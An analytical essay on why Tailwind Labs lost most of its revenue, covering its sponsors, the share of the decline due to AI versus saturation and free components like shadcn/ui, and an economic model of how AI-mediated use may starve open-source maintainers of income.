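Few sponsors said how much they gave. The clearest exception is Sanity, which makes software for managing website content. Hillestad and Melvær (2026) report in *Open Source Pledge 2025* that Sanity committed $30,000 to Tailwind in 2025 and raised this to $60,000 after the layoffs. PostHog's *Open source sponsorship* lists a payment of $2,500 a month, but there is no evidence that it was a response to the layoffs.

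The other sponsors' payments are best estimated from the level they joined at. A Partner paid $5,000 a month in January, so Gumroad and Profound presumably agreed to $60,000 a year each. Google AI Studio and Lovable probably did too, since Tailwind Labs' *Google AI Studio* and *Lovable* describe them as partners. That is less certain, because Tailwind Labs later stopped publishing prices and began tailoring each deal. Rauch said he had also contacted Wathan about a longer-term commitment, but he gave no terms.

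### What a sponsorship bought

Tailwind Labs' *Support the future of Tailwind CSS* sets out the three sponsorship levels. In *How can Tailwind CSS be so popular yet still struggle with sustainability?*, Mensching (2026) counted the companies at each level on the framework's website around January 9.

| Level | Price per month | Main benefits | Companies | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | $5,000 | Permanent logo on the homepage, faster bug fixes | 34 | $170,000 |
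| Ambassador | $2,500 | Rotating logo on the homepage, private chat channel | 4 | $10,000 |
| Supporter | $500 | Logo on the sponsors page | 32 | $16,000 |

That makes 70 companies and $196,000 a month, or about $2.35 million a year, if they all paid the list price.

Every level also included the perks of Tailwind Insiders, a $120-a-year scheme for individuals that Wathan had launched in July 2025. The perks included early documentation, color themes for code editors and the AGENTS.md file that had caused trouble in the pull request. Ambassadors and Partners also got Tailwind Plus for their whole team, but a team of up to 25 could buy it outright for $979, so sponsors paying $5,000 a month were not doing so for the components.

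The sponsors were mostly buying exposure. Tailwind Labs told prospective sponsors that its website had over 10 million visitors a month, and it usually turned away companies that sold rival Tailwind templates. In Tailwind Labs' *Partners*, a later version of the sales pitch, the head of the email service Resend says the homepage put his company "in front of exactly the developers we want to reach". A Vercel executive instead praises the direct access to Tailwind's engineers over Slack, which lets his team sort out problems quickly.

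So part of the new income depended on the same website as the old. If people use AI assistants instead of visiting the documentation, a sponsor's logo there is worth less too. The bug fixes, the direct line and the assurance that somebody is still maintaining the framework would keep their value.

### How much sponsors were already paying

A commenter on Hacker News counted 29 companies that had been sponsoring Tailwind before the crisis, 16 of them at $60,000 a year, and put the total at $1.1 million. People found it hard to understand why a company with that much sponsorship had just laid off most of its engineers.

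The price list supports the arithmetic. If three of the other 13 companies were Ambassadors and ten were Supporters, the yearly total was

**16 × $60,000 + 3 × $30,000 + 10 × $6,000 = $1,110,000**

It is more doubtful that all 16 companies were sponsors before January 8. PPC Land also lists 16 companies it believed were sponsors before that date, but two of them, Gumroad and Profound, announced their sponsorships that day. If the commenter counted the same 16 companies, the count probably included these two newcomers, and the earlier total was about $990,000. PPC Land's own estimate of roughly $1 million is therefore the safer figure.

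Sponsorship of a million dollars a year is about $83,000 a month, which may explain why Wathan's figures for the decline didn't fit together. The 80% fall seemed to leave only about $131,000 a month, too little for both the team and the surplus. But if the 80% referred only to product sales, adding sponsorship would bring monthly revenue to about $214,000. That would have covered the team and put total revenue 67% below the peak, close to the "maybe 70%" that Walling remembered.

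This is a guess, since Wathan has not said whether he included sponsorship, but it fits the timing. If most of the sponsors arrived after the July launch, the income they added over six months nearly offset the products' decline of $15,000 a month. Total revenue would then have been roughly flat in late 2025, so the decline Wathan plotted over Christmas must have been in product sales, unless those were falling about twice as fast as he said.

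It also means the partner program was doing better than his complaints about finding sponsors suggest. A million dollars a year in sponsorship is a lot for an open-source project, but it wasn't enough to pay eight people at Tailwind Labs' salaries.

### Enough to pay the bills, for now

The January sponsors roughly doubled that income. Around late March, Wathan said in Startups for the Rest of Us' *What happens when AI starts competing with your open source business?* that company sponsorships alone covered expenses, "without us even worrying about the products".

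Mensching's count makes this plausible. At $196,000 a month, sponsorship would probably have paid for the original team too, which cost about $125,000 to $135,000 a month on the estimates above. Hiring on that basis may still have been risky, because sponsors paid by the month and could cancel at any time.

Wathan was unsure how long the sponsorship money would last, and said he couldn't bet the business on the sponsors staying. He was grateful for the money, and told Pragmatic AI that in many ways it was the best kind of revenue, since the sponsors only expected him to maintain and improve the framework. But he had always been wary of relying on what he called charity, which is "the first line item for someone to cut" when a company runs short. He also thought the sponsors had got very good publicity, because $5,000 a month let a company look good in a news story about people losing their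 jobs to AI.

Mensching, who runs the software company FireGiant and has maintained open-source projects for years, had the same worry. He compared the rescue to the aftermath of Heartbleed, a security flaw that researchers found in 2014 in OpenSSL, the free software that encrypts much of the web's traffic. Heartbleed brought in millions for a year or two, he wrote, and then the money dropped off as people forgot about the flaw.

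His answer is the Open Source Maintenance Fee, a scheme he created. The source code stays free, but companies pay a small monthly fee to use the ready-packaged version. He estimates that at least 26,000 companies use Tailwind. If they all paid $10 a month, the fee would bring in $260,000 a month. His own project had 170 paying companies after nine months.

### Sympathy, and who should pay

Individual developers also helped by buying licenses. Walling said on Startups for the Rest of Us that people in his private chat groups were buying them even though they didn't use Tailwind. Neither he nor Wathan gave sales figures, and Wathan credited the corporate sponsors with changing the company's finances.

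Some people were impatient with those who had been demanding a free feature from a company in trouble. Wathan told Pragmatic AI he was used to contributors who took any delay as a personal attack. On Hacker News, some people argued that Tailwind should never have been a business. Someone replied that they couldn't also expect prompt attention to pull requests, because volunteers working in their spare time would leave even more of them unanswered.

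The Open Source Pledge, a campaign whose members promise to pay maintainers at least $2,000 a year for every developer they employ, saw a chance to recruit. In *You Have No Excuse for Tailwind*, Whitacre told companies that had not joined, "You have no excuse." Sanity, a member, pledged $146,000 for 2025, enough for 73 developers at the minimum rate. Tailwind received 41% of that, and 17 other recipients shared the remaining $86,000.

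Frontend Masters, which sells programming courses, also belongs to the Pledge but spends its money very differently. Grabanski (2026), in *Supporting Open Source in 2026*, explains that it spreads $50,000 a year over more than 350 projects, or about $140 each. He thinks it is unhealthy for famous projects to hold large unspent sums while nobody notices the small ones they depend on. He once maintained an open-source project himself, jQuery UI Datepicker, a calendar widget that he says was the most used interface component on the web for over a decade. He earned about $500 from it in total, then stopped maintaining it and started a business.

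Both approaches have a problem. An income of $140 a year is not enough to live on, though a small project may collect that amount from many companies. Most of Tailwind's sponsors signed up only after the story of its layoffs went viral, and a little-known maintainer is unlikely to get that kind of attention.

### The salaries and the AI enthusiast

The harshest criticism came from *When the tech leopard eats your face*, a post on the web-development blog Go Make Things. It argues that Tailwind let companies give styling work to programmers who barely knew CSS, which drove down the pay of those who did, and that Wathan was now losing out to a technology he enjoyed using himself. It calls this "less tragic and more poetic". The post expresses limited sympathy for the engineers, who it says were making $275,000 a year while CSS specialists struggled to cover rent and food.

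The salary figure comes from job advertisements in 2024, when Tailwind Labs offered $275,000 for each of two remote positions, a design engineer and a staff software engineer. The advertisements don't prove what the three people who lost their jobs were earning, but Wathan has been open about paying well. He told Startups for the Rest of Us that nobody at the company had ever asked for a raise and that everyone had received several.

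Four engineers at $275,000 cost $1.1 million a year, as much as the Hacker News estimate of sponsorship income, so the salaries did matter. Halving them would have saved about $46,000 a month, but revenue was falling fast enough to cancel out that saving in three months.

As for the blog's claim about the pay of CSS specialists, it offers no figures.

Wathan is enthusiastic about AI, even though he says it hurt his sales. He told Pragmatic AI that it was the most transformative thing he had used in his programming career. He now gives Claude the sort of small job he used to post in the team's chat for whoever had five minutes, and he said AI could replace certain roles at software companies. However, the reason he gave for the layoffs was falling revenue, not that Claude could do the work.

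Wathan refused to keep the team on with the founders' own money, and suspected that people who had never run a business found this hard to accept. He was open about how well the founders had done, saying it felt as though he had "basically gotten an exit", the kind of payout a founder gets from selling a company. He argued that it makes no sense to subsidize a failing business. That is a fair argument about investment, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks the engineers who helped make those profits had a claim on some of them.

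### Do AI companies owe Tailwind anything?

Many developers thought that AI companies were indebted to Tailwind, whether or not Osika meant that when he said "we owe them a lot." PPC Land argues that these companies trained their models on Tailwind material that was free to read, and now charge subscribers $20 to $200 a month for tools that write Tailwind code. By one estimate it cites, Lovable had $250 million in annual revenue, about 4,000 times the amount of a $60,000 sponsorship. Tom Preston-Werner, a co-founder of GitHub, said that the large AI companies could easily set aside part of their revenue for the projects behind their training data, but none had announced a program to do so.

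PPC Land reports that the AI code editor Cursor was already sponsoring Tailwind before January, so its claim that AI companies had paid Tailwind nothing until then is overstated.

In February, LeadDev's *What Tailwind teaches us about open source in the age of AI* (2026) reported a consensus among open-source experts that AI companies have no responsibility to fund these projects, though it quotes only a couple of people in support. Carlos Rolo, who manages open-source contributions at the data-storage company NetApp, said the code was there for everyone to use and asked, "So what claims can we now go after?" He thought the companies that benefit from a framework should pay for it. Tom Wilkie of Grafana Labs, which sells monitoring software built on open source, was unsympathetic to projects that wanted payment from AI companies and preferred that they use a tool that "knows everything about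 your software".

Rolo's rule exempts fewer AI companies than it seems to. Lovable puts Tailwind in every app it generates, so it benefits from the framework at least as directly as Sanity does and should pay for the same reason. The disagreement is about companies whose only connection to Tailwind is that they trained a model on it.

Their legal position looks fairly strong. The MIT license lets anyone copy the code, although PPC Land notes that the law on AI training is unsettled. Some developers wanted future versions to carry a stricter license, the AGPL, which can require companies to publish the source code of online services built on the software. That change would not affect versions already released, and it would probably drive users away. It also wouldn't bring back readers who now ask an assistant what "px-4" means instead of looking it up, since doing so doesn't break any license.

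There is still a moral case that companies should share some of what they earn from other people's unpaid work, and Preston-Werner's proposal doesn't depend on winning in court. But Wathan didn't press the moral case when he spoke to Pragmatic AI. He said he didn't really resent people using AI in place of his products, called it "progress in our field", and thought it was his job to adapt.

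## How much of the revenue loss was due to AI

Visits to the Tailwind CSS documentation fell to about 0.6 of their early-2023 level, and revenue fell to about 0.2. Dividing revenue by visits gives the change in revenue per visit:

**0.2 / 0.6 = 0.33**

By late 2025, Tailwind Labs was earning a third as much per visit as it had at the peak. The decline in visits alone would have cut revenue by 40%, so most of the loss came from visitors buying less. AI probably explains most of the decline in visits. Its effect on purchases is less clear, because the company also faced free competitors and a shrinking supply of new customers.

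### Lost visits explain about a third of the fall

The share of the loss due to lost visits depends on which change is counted first. Visits fell 40% and revenue fell 80%, so revenue per visit fell by about two-thirds. Suppose revenue was $100 at the peak. If visits fall first, revenue drops to $60, and the fall in revenue per visit then takes it to $20, so each change accounts for $40, or half the loss. If revenue per visit falls first, revenue drops to $33, and the lost visits then take it to $20, so they account for only $13, or 17% of the loss.

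Logarithms avoid this problem because they turn multiplication into addition, so a 40% cut counts the same whenever it happens:

**log(0.6) / log(0.2) = 0.32**

On this scale, lost visits account for 32% of the fall and lower revenue per visit for the other 68%. The split changes with the size of the fall in revenue:

| Fall in revenue | Revenue per visit, compared with the peak | Share of the fall due to lost visits |
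|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.50 | 42% |
| 80% | 0.33 | 32% |
| 90% | 0.17 | 22% |

Walling's "maybe 70%" gives the top row. The correct row depends on what Wathan meant by revenue. Sponsorship does not come from documentation visitors buying templates, so the calculation should use product sales alone. If Wathan's 80% excluded sponsorship, the middle row is correct. If it included sponsorship, product sales must have fallen by more than 80%, and lost visits account for less than a third of the fall.

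Comparing the fall in visits with the fall in revenue also requires measuring both from the same date. In the comment that Willison (2026) quoted, Wathan measured the fall in visits from early 2023 but gave no starting date for revenue. He has since said that revenue peaked at the beginning of 2023, so the missing date is probably not a serious problem.

A bigger worry is the assumption that the lost visits were as likely to lead to a sale as the remaining ones. If the lost visits were twice as likely to, losing them would have cut sales by 57% and accounted for 53% of the fall. If they were half as likely to, they would account for only 18%. There are reasons to expect either. Beginners who now learn Tailwind from an AI assistant would have been good prospects, because they don't already own a license. But many of the lost visits must have come from developers who already had one.

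### Was Tailwind running out of new customers?

Wathan said on Startups for the Rest of Us that revenue peaked just as Tailwind CSS had "sort of saturated the developer market". Until then, people were still discovering the framework and switching to it from other tools, but by that point nearly everyone who might want it had heard of it. In the 2025 State of React survey, 78% of respondents had used Tailwind, according to Certificates.dev's *Breaking Down State of React 2025 Results*. Respondents to such surveys are keener on new tools than most developers, but they are also the kind of people who might buy React templates.

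Saturation alone could in principle cause a large fall in revenue. Suppose 100,000 developers might ever buy a license, and 30% of those without one buy it each year. Sales are 30,000 in the first year, then 21,000, 14,700 and 10,290. They fall by 66% in three years, almost exactly as much as Tailwind's revenue per visit did. The 30% is invented and happens to give this result, and in reality new developers keep joining the pool. Still, the example shows that a large, smooth decline is not by itself evidence that AI was the cause.

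The available figures suggest a smaller effect. Tailwind CSS gained 11,300 GitHub stars in 2023, according to JavaScript Rising Stars, an annual ranking of JavaScript projects. From December 2024 to about March 2026 it gained roughly 10,200, or 8,200 a year, which is about 28% fewer than in 2023. If the number of new potential customers fell by the same proportion, this would account for about a fifth of the fall in revenue on a logarithmic scale. This estimate is crude. Someone who gets Tailwind from a coding agent may never visit its GitHub page, so the number of new users may have fallen less than the number of new stars.

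Wathan also wrote in January 2026 that Tailwind was "growing faster than it ever has". This is compatible with his other statements if the growth was in projects and automated builds, or came from people who build with AI and don't think of themselves as web developers. Such growth would have brought in few new buyers for a $299 collection of code.

### Free components arrived at the peak

The competition also changed in early 2023. Wathan said Tailwind Labs had few competitors at its peak, "especially not as much like free open source competition". It soon had to compete with shadcn/ui, the free component collection that Claude Code now favors.

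The project began in January 2023, just as Tailwind's decline started. It gained 6,800 GitHub stars that month and 39,500 over the year, more than any other project in the ranking and three and a half times as many as Tailwind CSS. In State of React's *Component Libraries*, the share of respondents who had used it rose from 20% in 2023 to 42% in 2024. It gained another 26,000 stars in 2025, according to heise online's *React Development*.

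shadcn/ui was also an unusually close substitute for Tailwind Plus. Most component libraries are packages that developers install and adjust through the settings provided, but shadcn/ui copies its source code into a project, where the developer can change any of it. *UI Component Libraries, shadcn/ui, and the Revenge of Copypasta* (Holterhoff, 2025) puts shadcn/ui and Tailwind Plus in the same category of ready-styled components. Both use Tailwind classes and give the customer code to keep, but shadcn/ui is free. Its success also owed a lot to the popularity of Tailwind CSS, so Tailwind Labs' free framework was helping a competitor of its paid product.

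daisyUI, another free library built on Tailwind, is a weaker explanation. Its creator, Saadeghi, in *daisyUI 2025 Wrapped*, reports 13 million downloads in 2024 and 22 million in 2025, up from the 7.7 million that daisyUI recorded for 2023. This is fast growth, but Tailwind's own weekly installs roughly doubled during 2025. At about 530,000 a week, daisyUI's downloads were only around 2% of Tailwind's at the end of that year.

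If free components caused most of the loss, sales should have started falling in 2023, before AI could build good pages, and sales to React developers should have fallen fastest, because shadcn/ui is written for React. Sales did start falling in 2023, but Tailwind Labs has not published sales by type of customer, so nobody outside the company can check whether sales to React developers fell fastest.

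The effects of free competition and AI also became hard to separate. By the end of 2023, Vercel's v0 could turn a written description into an interface made of shadcn/ui components. Holterhoff found that by April 2025 the app generators Bolt and Lovable also built on shadcn/ui. Shadcn/ui suits AI assistants because all of its code is in the project, where an assistant can read and rewrite it.

When a developer in 2025 asked an AI agent for a pricing table and got one made of shadcn/ui parts, Tailwind Labs lost the sale to both the agent and shadcn/ui. She might have found shadcn/ui herself without AI, and the agent could have written the table from scratch if shadcn/ui hadn't existed.

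### When AI-generated components could have mattered

AI-generated components became a better explanation for lost sales as coding agents improved. The State of CSS 2026 survey's *Other Tools* section suggests that the main threat to Tailwind may be developers using no framework, partly because language models can "easily generate ad-hoc design systems and component libraries". This is the organizers' interpretation, and it describes 2026 better than 2023.

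The shape of the decline could help separate the effect of AI from that of saturation. With saturation, the pool of buyers shrinks and sales fall by about the same percentage each year, so the losses in dollars get smaller. Percentage losses caused by improving AI tools should start small and grow.

Wathan's figure of $15,000 a month would support the AI explanation if sales fell by that amount every month. Ending 80% down would then mean that the decline sped up from about 2% a month at the peak to more than 10% a month by the end of 2025. But he described the trend only as "pretty consistent", and it isn't clear how far back he measured it. He has also dated the slide both to early 2023 and to roughly the past two years. If sales fell by much more than $15,000 a month in 2023, the curve looks more like market saturation or competition from free products. His graph would show how fast sales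 fell in each period, but he hasn't published it.

Later sales can't answer it either, since Wathan closed the paid products to new customers in September 2026.

### Would subscriptions have helped?

One-time licenses could not have caused the fall on their own, because they hurt a company only when the number of new customers drops.

The switch to a single payment for everything, about half a year before revenue peaked, may also have made the fall look worse by raising the peak. If many existing customers paid to upgrade, some of the revenue from what Wathan called a "really booming period" could not recur. Those customers didn't pay again when the company renamed its main product, because Wathan promised in *Tailwind UI is now Tailwind Plus* that everyone with an all-access license would get the new version free.

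Walling thinks an annual subscription would have worked. He suggested charging $399 up front, then $399 or perhaps $199 a year for updates and support. Customers who stopped paying could keep using what they had. He expected slower growth in the good years, then a plateau and a much gentler decline. He learned the risk of one-time sales in the 2008 financial crisis, when his own fell 90% from one month to the next. He would also have sold companies a package at $5,000 or $10,000 a year, because businesses rarely cancel such contracts.

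Wathan agreed about businesses, and said subscriptions for teams might have made "a pretty substantial difference". But he expected individuals to cancel at the high rates common among subscription courses, and thought the company would have earned less from them in total. Once people could generate components with AI, he said, "they would have canceled anyways."

An invented example shows what the disagreement depends on. A company gains 1,000 new customers a year for three years, then 700, 400 and 200 in the next three. With one-time licenses, the number of payments each year equals the number of new customers. With an annual subscription at the same price, half of the previous year's customers also renew. In the last column, customers start using AI after year 0, and only a fifth renew from then on.

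| Year | One-time licenses | Annual, half renew | Annual, a fifth renew after year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,750 | 1,750 |
| 1 | 700 | 1,575 | 1,050 |
| 2 | 400 | 1,188 | 610 |
| 3 | 200 | 794 | 322 |

If half the customers keep renewing their subscriptions, revenue falls 55%, compared with 80% under one-time licenses, which is Walling's point. If most of them cancel because of AI, revenue falls 82%. So Wathan could be right that subscriptions would not have prevented the collapse.

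Even so, the company in the last column collects 322 payments in the final year, against 200 with one-time licenses. It would collect fewer only if the subscription put off more than 38% of would-be buyers. Wathan believes that one-time pricing brought in far more buyers, but he has no figures for the alternative and admitted that he couldn't go back and test it, and Walling was also relying on what he called his gut.

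### Other companies that lost traffic or sales

Laracasts is the most useful comparison because it sold to many of the same developers but charged them differently. Its founder, Jeffrey Way, told a user on the site that its exams required an active subscription. In Tighten's *The Education Business in an AI World*, recorded in February 2026, Way said revenue had grown over the years until 2025 and then fallen every month. He called AI's effect on his business "somewhat catastrophic".

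Laracasts laid off many of its educators the same week Tailwind Labs laid off its engineers, according to *Newsletter / Jan 2026* (Francis, 2026). Laracasts cut 40% of its staff, according to *I'm Done* (Second Brain, 2026), notes on a video Way made that month.

Subscriptions evidently didn't protect Laracasts, which supports Wathan's view. But Way gave no percentages, so Laracasts' revenue may have fallen more slowly than Tailwind's, as Walling would expect.

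Laracasts kept growing for two years after 2023, which is odd if AI was already ruining businesses that sold to web developers by then. Renewals can hide a drop in new subscribers for a while, but probably not for two years. Early chatbots could replace a quick look at the documentation much better than they could replace a three-hour course. That would explain why Tailwind lost visits first, but not why the remaining visitors bought less. For 2023 and 2024, free components and saturation better explain why they bought less.

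Josh Comeau, who sells web development courses, provides stronger evidence that AI was the cause. In a July 2026 post that Willison (2026) quoted, he said that his newly released third course was on track to sell about a third as many copies as usual. Saturation doesn't easily explain this, because even his most loyal customers could not already own a new course. He mostly blamed AI, because people could get personal tutoring from a language model and many were reluctant to spend money on programming skills when they weren't sure the jobs would still exist. Other course creators had told him their revenue was down by half or more.

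Fears about jobs could also have hurt Tailwind Labs. A freelancer who expects to leave web development has little reason to buy a lifetime license for templates, whether or not AI can write good ones.

Code With Andrea's *My 2025 in Review* is less informative, because several things besides AI could have reduced sales. In it, a teacher of the app-building toolkit Flutter reports that his revenue in 2025 was less than half that of 2024. He lists AI among the reasons, along with changes to search and social media algorithms, a weak job market and less interest in long courses. He had also moved to another country, published fewer articles and released no new courses.

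Through TinySeed, his startup investment program, Walling knew of two to four companies that sold interface components. He said AI was hurting them badly too, because developers no longer think about buying a component when an assistant can write the code. These companies are the closest matches to Tailwind Plus, and their troubles make it less likely that Tailwind caused all of its own problems. But they presumably competed with the same free libraries, so they don't help separate the effect of free competition from the effect of AI.

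Business Insider, a news site that lost readers rather than buyers of code, told employees on December 2, 2026 that it would cut about 25% of its staff. *Business Insider to cut 25% of staff* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the site's chief executive, Christian Baesler, blamed unreliable traffic from search engines and social networks, along with AI systems that answer people's questions themselves. The site had already cut 21% of its staff in May 2025, when its previous head warned that 70% of the business was sensitive to swings in traffic. If it hired nobody in between, the two cuts removed about 41% of the staff it had before May 2025.

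This supports one part of Wathan's account, that a business can lose a lot of money when people get answers without visiting its website. But AI was only part of the cause in that case, because social networks were also sending fewer readers. The case also doesn't explain why people who did reach Tailwind's documentation bought less.

### A rough split

On the logarithmic scale, lost visits account for about 32% of the fall in revenue, and AI probably caused most of that. Saturation accounts for perhaps 20%, judging by GitHub stars. The remaining 48% is mostly due to AI-generated components, free libraries, or both. AI's share of the total ranges from 32%, if free libraries caused all of that 48%, to 80%, if generated components did.

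An even split between free libraries and generated components puts AI's share of the loss at 56%. That seems a fair guess, since free libraries better explain the losses of 2023 and 2024, and generated components those of 2025. The estimate for saturation could easily be wrong by half, and a developer whose agent installed shadcn/ui belongs in both groups. Still, it would be surprising if AI caused less than a third of the loss, or nearly all of it.

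Wathan's later view is close to this. In January 2026 he blamed only AI. By March he said that AI was not "necessarily the whole story", though it was "a big part of the story", and he also named saturation and free competitors. He told Pragmatic AI that he didn't think the layoffs were "quite as black and white" as the news stories suggested. His second account deserves more weight. He gave the first while upset, a day or so after laying people off, and by the time he gave the second he had a financial reason not to correct the simpler story, which had brought in dozens of sponsors.

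### Was AI an excuse?

Tom Wilkie of Grafana Labs told LeadDev that Tailwind was using AI as an excuse for not having built a successful business, and pointed out that open-source companies often failed before AI too. "Open source is not a business model," he said. Grafana gives away a limited version of its monitoring software and charges for a hosted one. Fewer than 1% of its 25 million users pay, but that is enough to support the company.

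Tailwind Labs doesn't fit this description very well, because its products had made the founders rich. The high failure rate of open-source companies also can't explain why this one did well for three years and then badly for three. Wilkie argues more convincingly that the company was fragile, because it had only one place to find customers and no repeat sales.

Some of the loss was avoidable. Jono Bacon, who advises companies on developer communities, told LeadDev that projects can still find an audience through events, YouTube and social networks such as Reddit. Wathan and Schoger had once been very good at this sort of marketing but had neglected it.

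Amanda Brock, who runs the industry group OpenUK, offered two explanations without choosing between them. The first was that Tailwind Labs didn't have a good enough business, since otherwise people would have bought the product. This explains little, because many people did buy it until something changed. The second was that the company was unlucky in its timing and too small to cope with the change as a bigger one might. The timing was certainly bad, with ChatGPT and shadcn/ui appearing within about two months of each other. Size may matter less than she suggests, since Business Insider cut a quarter of its staff even though it belongs to the large publisher Axel Springer.

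Dries Buytaert, who created the website software Drupal, thinks Tailwind's business had always been fragile and that AI "stress tested" it. In *AI is a business model stress test*, published on dri.es, he argues that AI lowers the price of anything you can fully specify, such as documentation or a ready-made card component, but can't yet replace work that somebody has to keep doing. "You can't prompt 99.95% uptime on Black Friday," he wrote. A host that promises this can be offline for only 43 seconds that day, and its customers pay for the staff and machines that keep the site running. Vercel gives away Next.js and sells hosting for the same reason.

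Buytaert has an interest in this conclusion because his company, Acquia, sells hosting for Drupal. It's still a good account of why visitors stopped buying. Tailwind Plus was a collection of finished code, and a developer who could describe the component she wanted to an AI assistant no longer had to pay for it. But shadcn/ui had shown in 2023 that people could copy such a product without AI by writing a free one. His distinction also leaves out the lost visits. Business Insider, a news site, has to produce something new every day, but it still lost readers when AI began answering their questions elsewhere.

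## The argument that AI use starves open source of income

The month after the layoffs, the programmer Julien Danjou (2026) generalized from Tailwind's troubles in an essay called *Open Source Is Getting Used to Death*. He argued that open source had always depended on an unwritten deal. Maintainers gave away their code, and in return some users read the documentation, reported bugs, sponsored the project or at least said they liked it. In his view, AI coding assistants let people use the code without doing any of these things. He expected the damage to compound as maintainers who hear from nobody give up, developers have AI write the missing software for them privately, and fewer people see any point in publishing their own.

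The argument has five premises:

1. AI coding assistants increase the use of open-source projects.
2. People who use a project through an assistant rarely read its documentation, ask questions about it or contact its maintainers.
3. That attention was the maintainers' reward, because it led to sales, sponsorship, job offers or thanks.
4. No other reward replaces it.
5. Maintainers who lose the reward stop maintaining their projects, or never publish them.

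If all five are true, heavier use through AI leaves less maintained open source for everyone.

The Tailwind case supports premises 2 and 3, since the documentation lost many readers who might have become customers. It is weaker evidence that AI caused the growth in use, because Tailwind CSS was already popular and automated builds inflate its install count. It counts against the claim that nothing replaces the lost reward, at least in the short run, because sponsors were covering the company's expenses by March. Wathan also kept maintaining the framework after he cut his team.

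Attention has fallen elsewhere too. Staltz (2026), in *AI Has Taken Over Open Source*, found that Google searches for React date pickers (calendars for choosing a date on a website) fell by about 80% between 2024 and 2026, while downloads of the package react-datepicker kept growing. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, counted 986 new questions on Stack Overflow in September 2026, against 207,000 in its busiest month, March 2014. That decline began years before ChatGPT, so AI can't explain all of it.

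Miklós Koren, an economist at Central European University in Vienna, and his colleagues provide more direct evidence. According to the article *Who Cleans Up After the Vibe Coding Party*, they tested six coding models and found that the packages the models often recommended gained many downloads but not the engagement that usually sustains maintainers. Their results link the extra use to the models' recommendations, which Tailwind's install counts can't do.

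### The model in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*

Koren, Békés, Hinz and Lohmann had put the argument into mathematical form in January 2026, and Danjou relied on their paper. Their model starts with a developer who pays an up-front cost to write a package and only then learns how good it is. Most packages turn out mediocre and a few turn out excellent. She then decides whether to share hers, which costs a further amount τ (tau) for packaging, documentation and upkeep. She shares it if the reward covers that cost:

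**π × n(q) ≥ τ**

Here q is the package's quality, n(q) is the share of all users it attracts, and π (pi) is the reward per user, which can include reputation and job offers as well as money. The total number of users is fixed, and the model sets it to one.

Users choose packages partly by quality and partly by personal taste:

**n(q) = q^σ / (S × Q^σ)**

S is the number of packages that developers share, Q is the average quality of those packages, and σ (sigma) measures how readily users switch to a better package. Koren and colleagues set σ at 1.5, so a package twice as good attracts 2.8 times as many users.

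Together, the developers' and users' choices determine how many packages developers share:

**S = (π / τ) × (γ – σ) / γ**

The last symbol, γ (gamma), describes how unequal packages are in quality, and a lower value means more outstanding packages. At the paper's value of 3, S is half of π / τ, so halving the reward per user halves the number of shared packages.

Users also choose whether to work with a package directly or through an AI agent. The proportion who choose AI is

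**v = ζ^θ / (1 + ζ^θ)**

where ζ (zeta) is the productivity of using a package through AI compared with using it directly, and θ (theta) is how readily people switch between the two. If they are equally productive, ζ is 1 and half of users choose AI. If AI is about a third more productive and θ is 3, 70% do.

AI then has two opposing effects. It makes existing packages more useful, by a factor of

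**u = (1 – v)^(–1/θ)**

Developers build new packages partly out of old ones, so this also lowers the up-front cost of making new ones. That cost shrinks by a factor of u^β, where β is the share of existing software in making new software. When 70% of users choose AI, u is 1.49 and the up-front cost falls 12%.

The opposing effect is on the reward. Koren and colleagues assume that people who use a package through AI contribute nothing to its maintainer, so

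**π = π₀ × (1 – v)**

where π₀ is the reward per user before AI. When 70% of users choose AI, it falls 70%. A 12% saving on writing the package can't make up for that.

The 70% is an example and not an estimate of how many people work this way. The other values come from earlier research, some of it on quite different products:

| Symbol | What it measures | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | Existing software's share in making new software | 1/3 | Studies of software and labor in companies' output |
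| γ | Inequality in package quality | 3 | GitHub stars |
| σ | Switching between packages | 1.5 | Demand for video game consoles |
| θ | Switching between direct and AI use | 3 or 4 | Experiments on programmers' productivity with AI |

### How a popular project stops being worth sharing

In a hypothetical example, a free charting library has 10,000 users, and its developer earns an average of $1 a year in course sales from each user who interacts with it directly. If all of them do, she earns $10,000, which is more than the $5,000 worth of time she spends maintaining the library, so sharing it is profitable.

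Then 70% of her users switch to an AI agent and never hear about the course. She earns $3,000, which is $2,000 less than her upkeep costs. Even if AI also brings in new users, raising her total to 15,000, she earns only $4,500 and still loses money. She now needs 16,667 users to break even, up from 5,000. A rival library with 40,000 users earns $12,000, so its developer keeps maintaining it.

When her library closes, its users move to the rival and to other surviving packages. In the model, packages keep closing until the remaining ones have enough direct users to be worth maintaining. If the number of packages falls 70%, the average survivor has 3.3 times as many users and earns the same total reward as before. The lasting harm is to users, who have fewer packages to choose from.

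Tailwind CSS did worse than predicted by the model, under which it should have been one of the survivors. Visits to its documentation fell even as use of the framework grew, and those who did visit bought less, a change the model leaves out. If use tripled and revenue fell 80%, revenue per unit of use fell about 93%, while visits per unit of use fell 80%.

### When only developers use AI, and when everyone does

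Koren and colleagues separate a short run, in which developers use AI to write packages but users still deal with those packages directly, from a long run in which users switch to AI as well. At v = 0.7 and θ = 3, their formulas give these changes from a world without AI:

| | Only developers use AI | Users switch too |
|---|---|---|
| Packages written | +16% | –74% |
| Packages shared | no change | –70% |
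| Average quality of shared packages | +5% | –5% |
| Overall benefit to users | +5% | –36% |

Open source improves in the short run because developers write more packages and share only the better ones. The number they share stays the same, since the extra packages compete for the same users.

In the long run, the reward per user has to stay high enough for developers to keep writing as many packages as before. The minimum is

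**π / π₀ ≥ (1 – v)^ω, where ω = (1/θ) / (1/β + 1/σ – 1/γ)**

With the paper's values, ω (omega) is 0.1. If 70% of users choose AI, the reward can fall by only 11%. People who use packages through AI would therefore have to contribute at least 84% as much as direct users do. If they contribute nothing, 84% of maintainers' income would have to come from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as grants.

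The 84% is a demanding figure, but it is what it takes to keep developers writing as many packages. Users can lose some packages and still be no worse off, because AI makes the remaining ones more useful. The same formulas put their break-even point at

**π / π₀ = (1 – v)^(σ/θ) = 0.3^0.5 = 0.55**

So the reward per user could fall 45% before users were worse off than without AI. Keeping the fall to 45% would require each AI user to contribute about 35% as much as a direct user, which is a much easier target for a payment scheme.

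### The assumptions that matter most

The 70% fall in shared packages follows almost directly from the assumption that AI users contribute nothing. The number of shared packages is proportional to the reward, so a 70% cut in the reward means 70% fewer packages. The model's further result is that cheaper development can't compensate for this cut, and that result is fairly robust. Koren and colleagues consider 2/3 a plausible upper limit for β, and even at that value cheaper development can offset only about a 20% fall in the reward.

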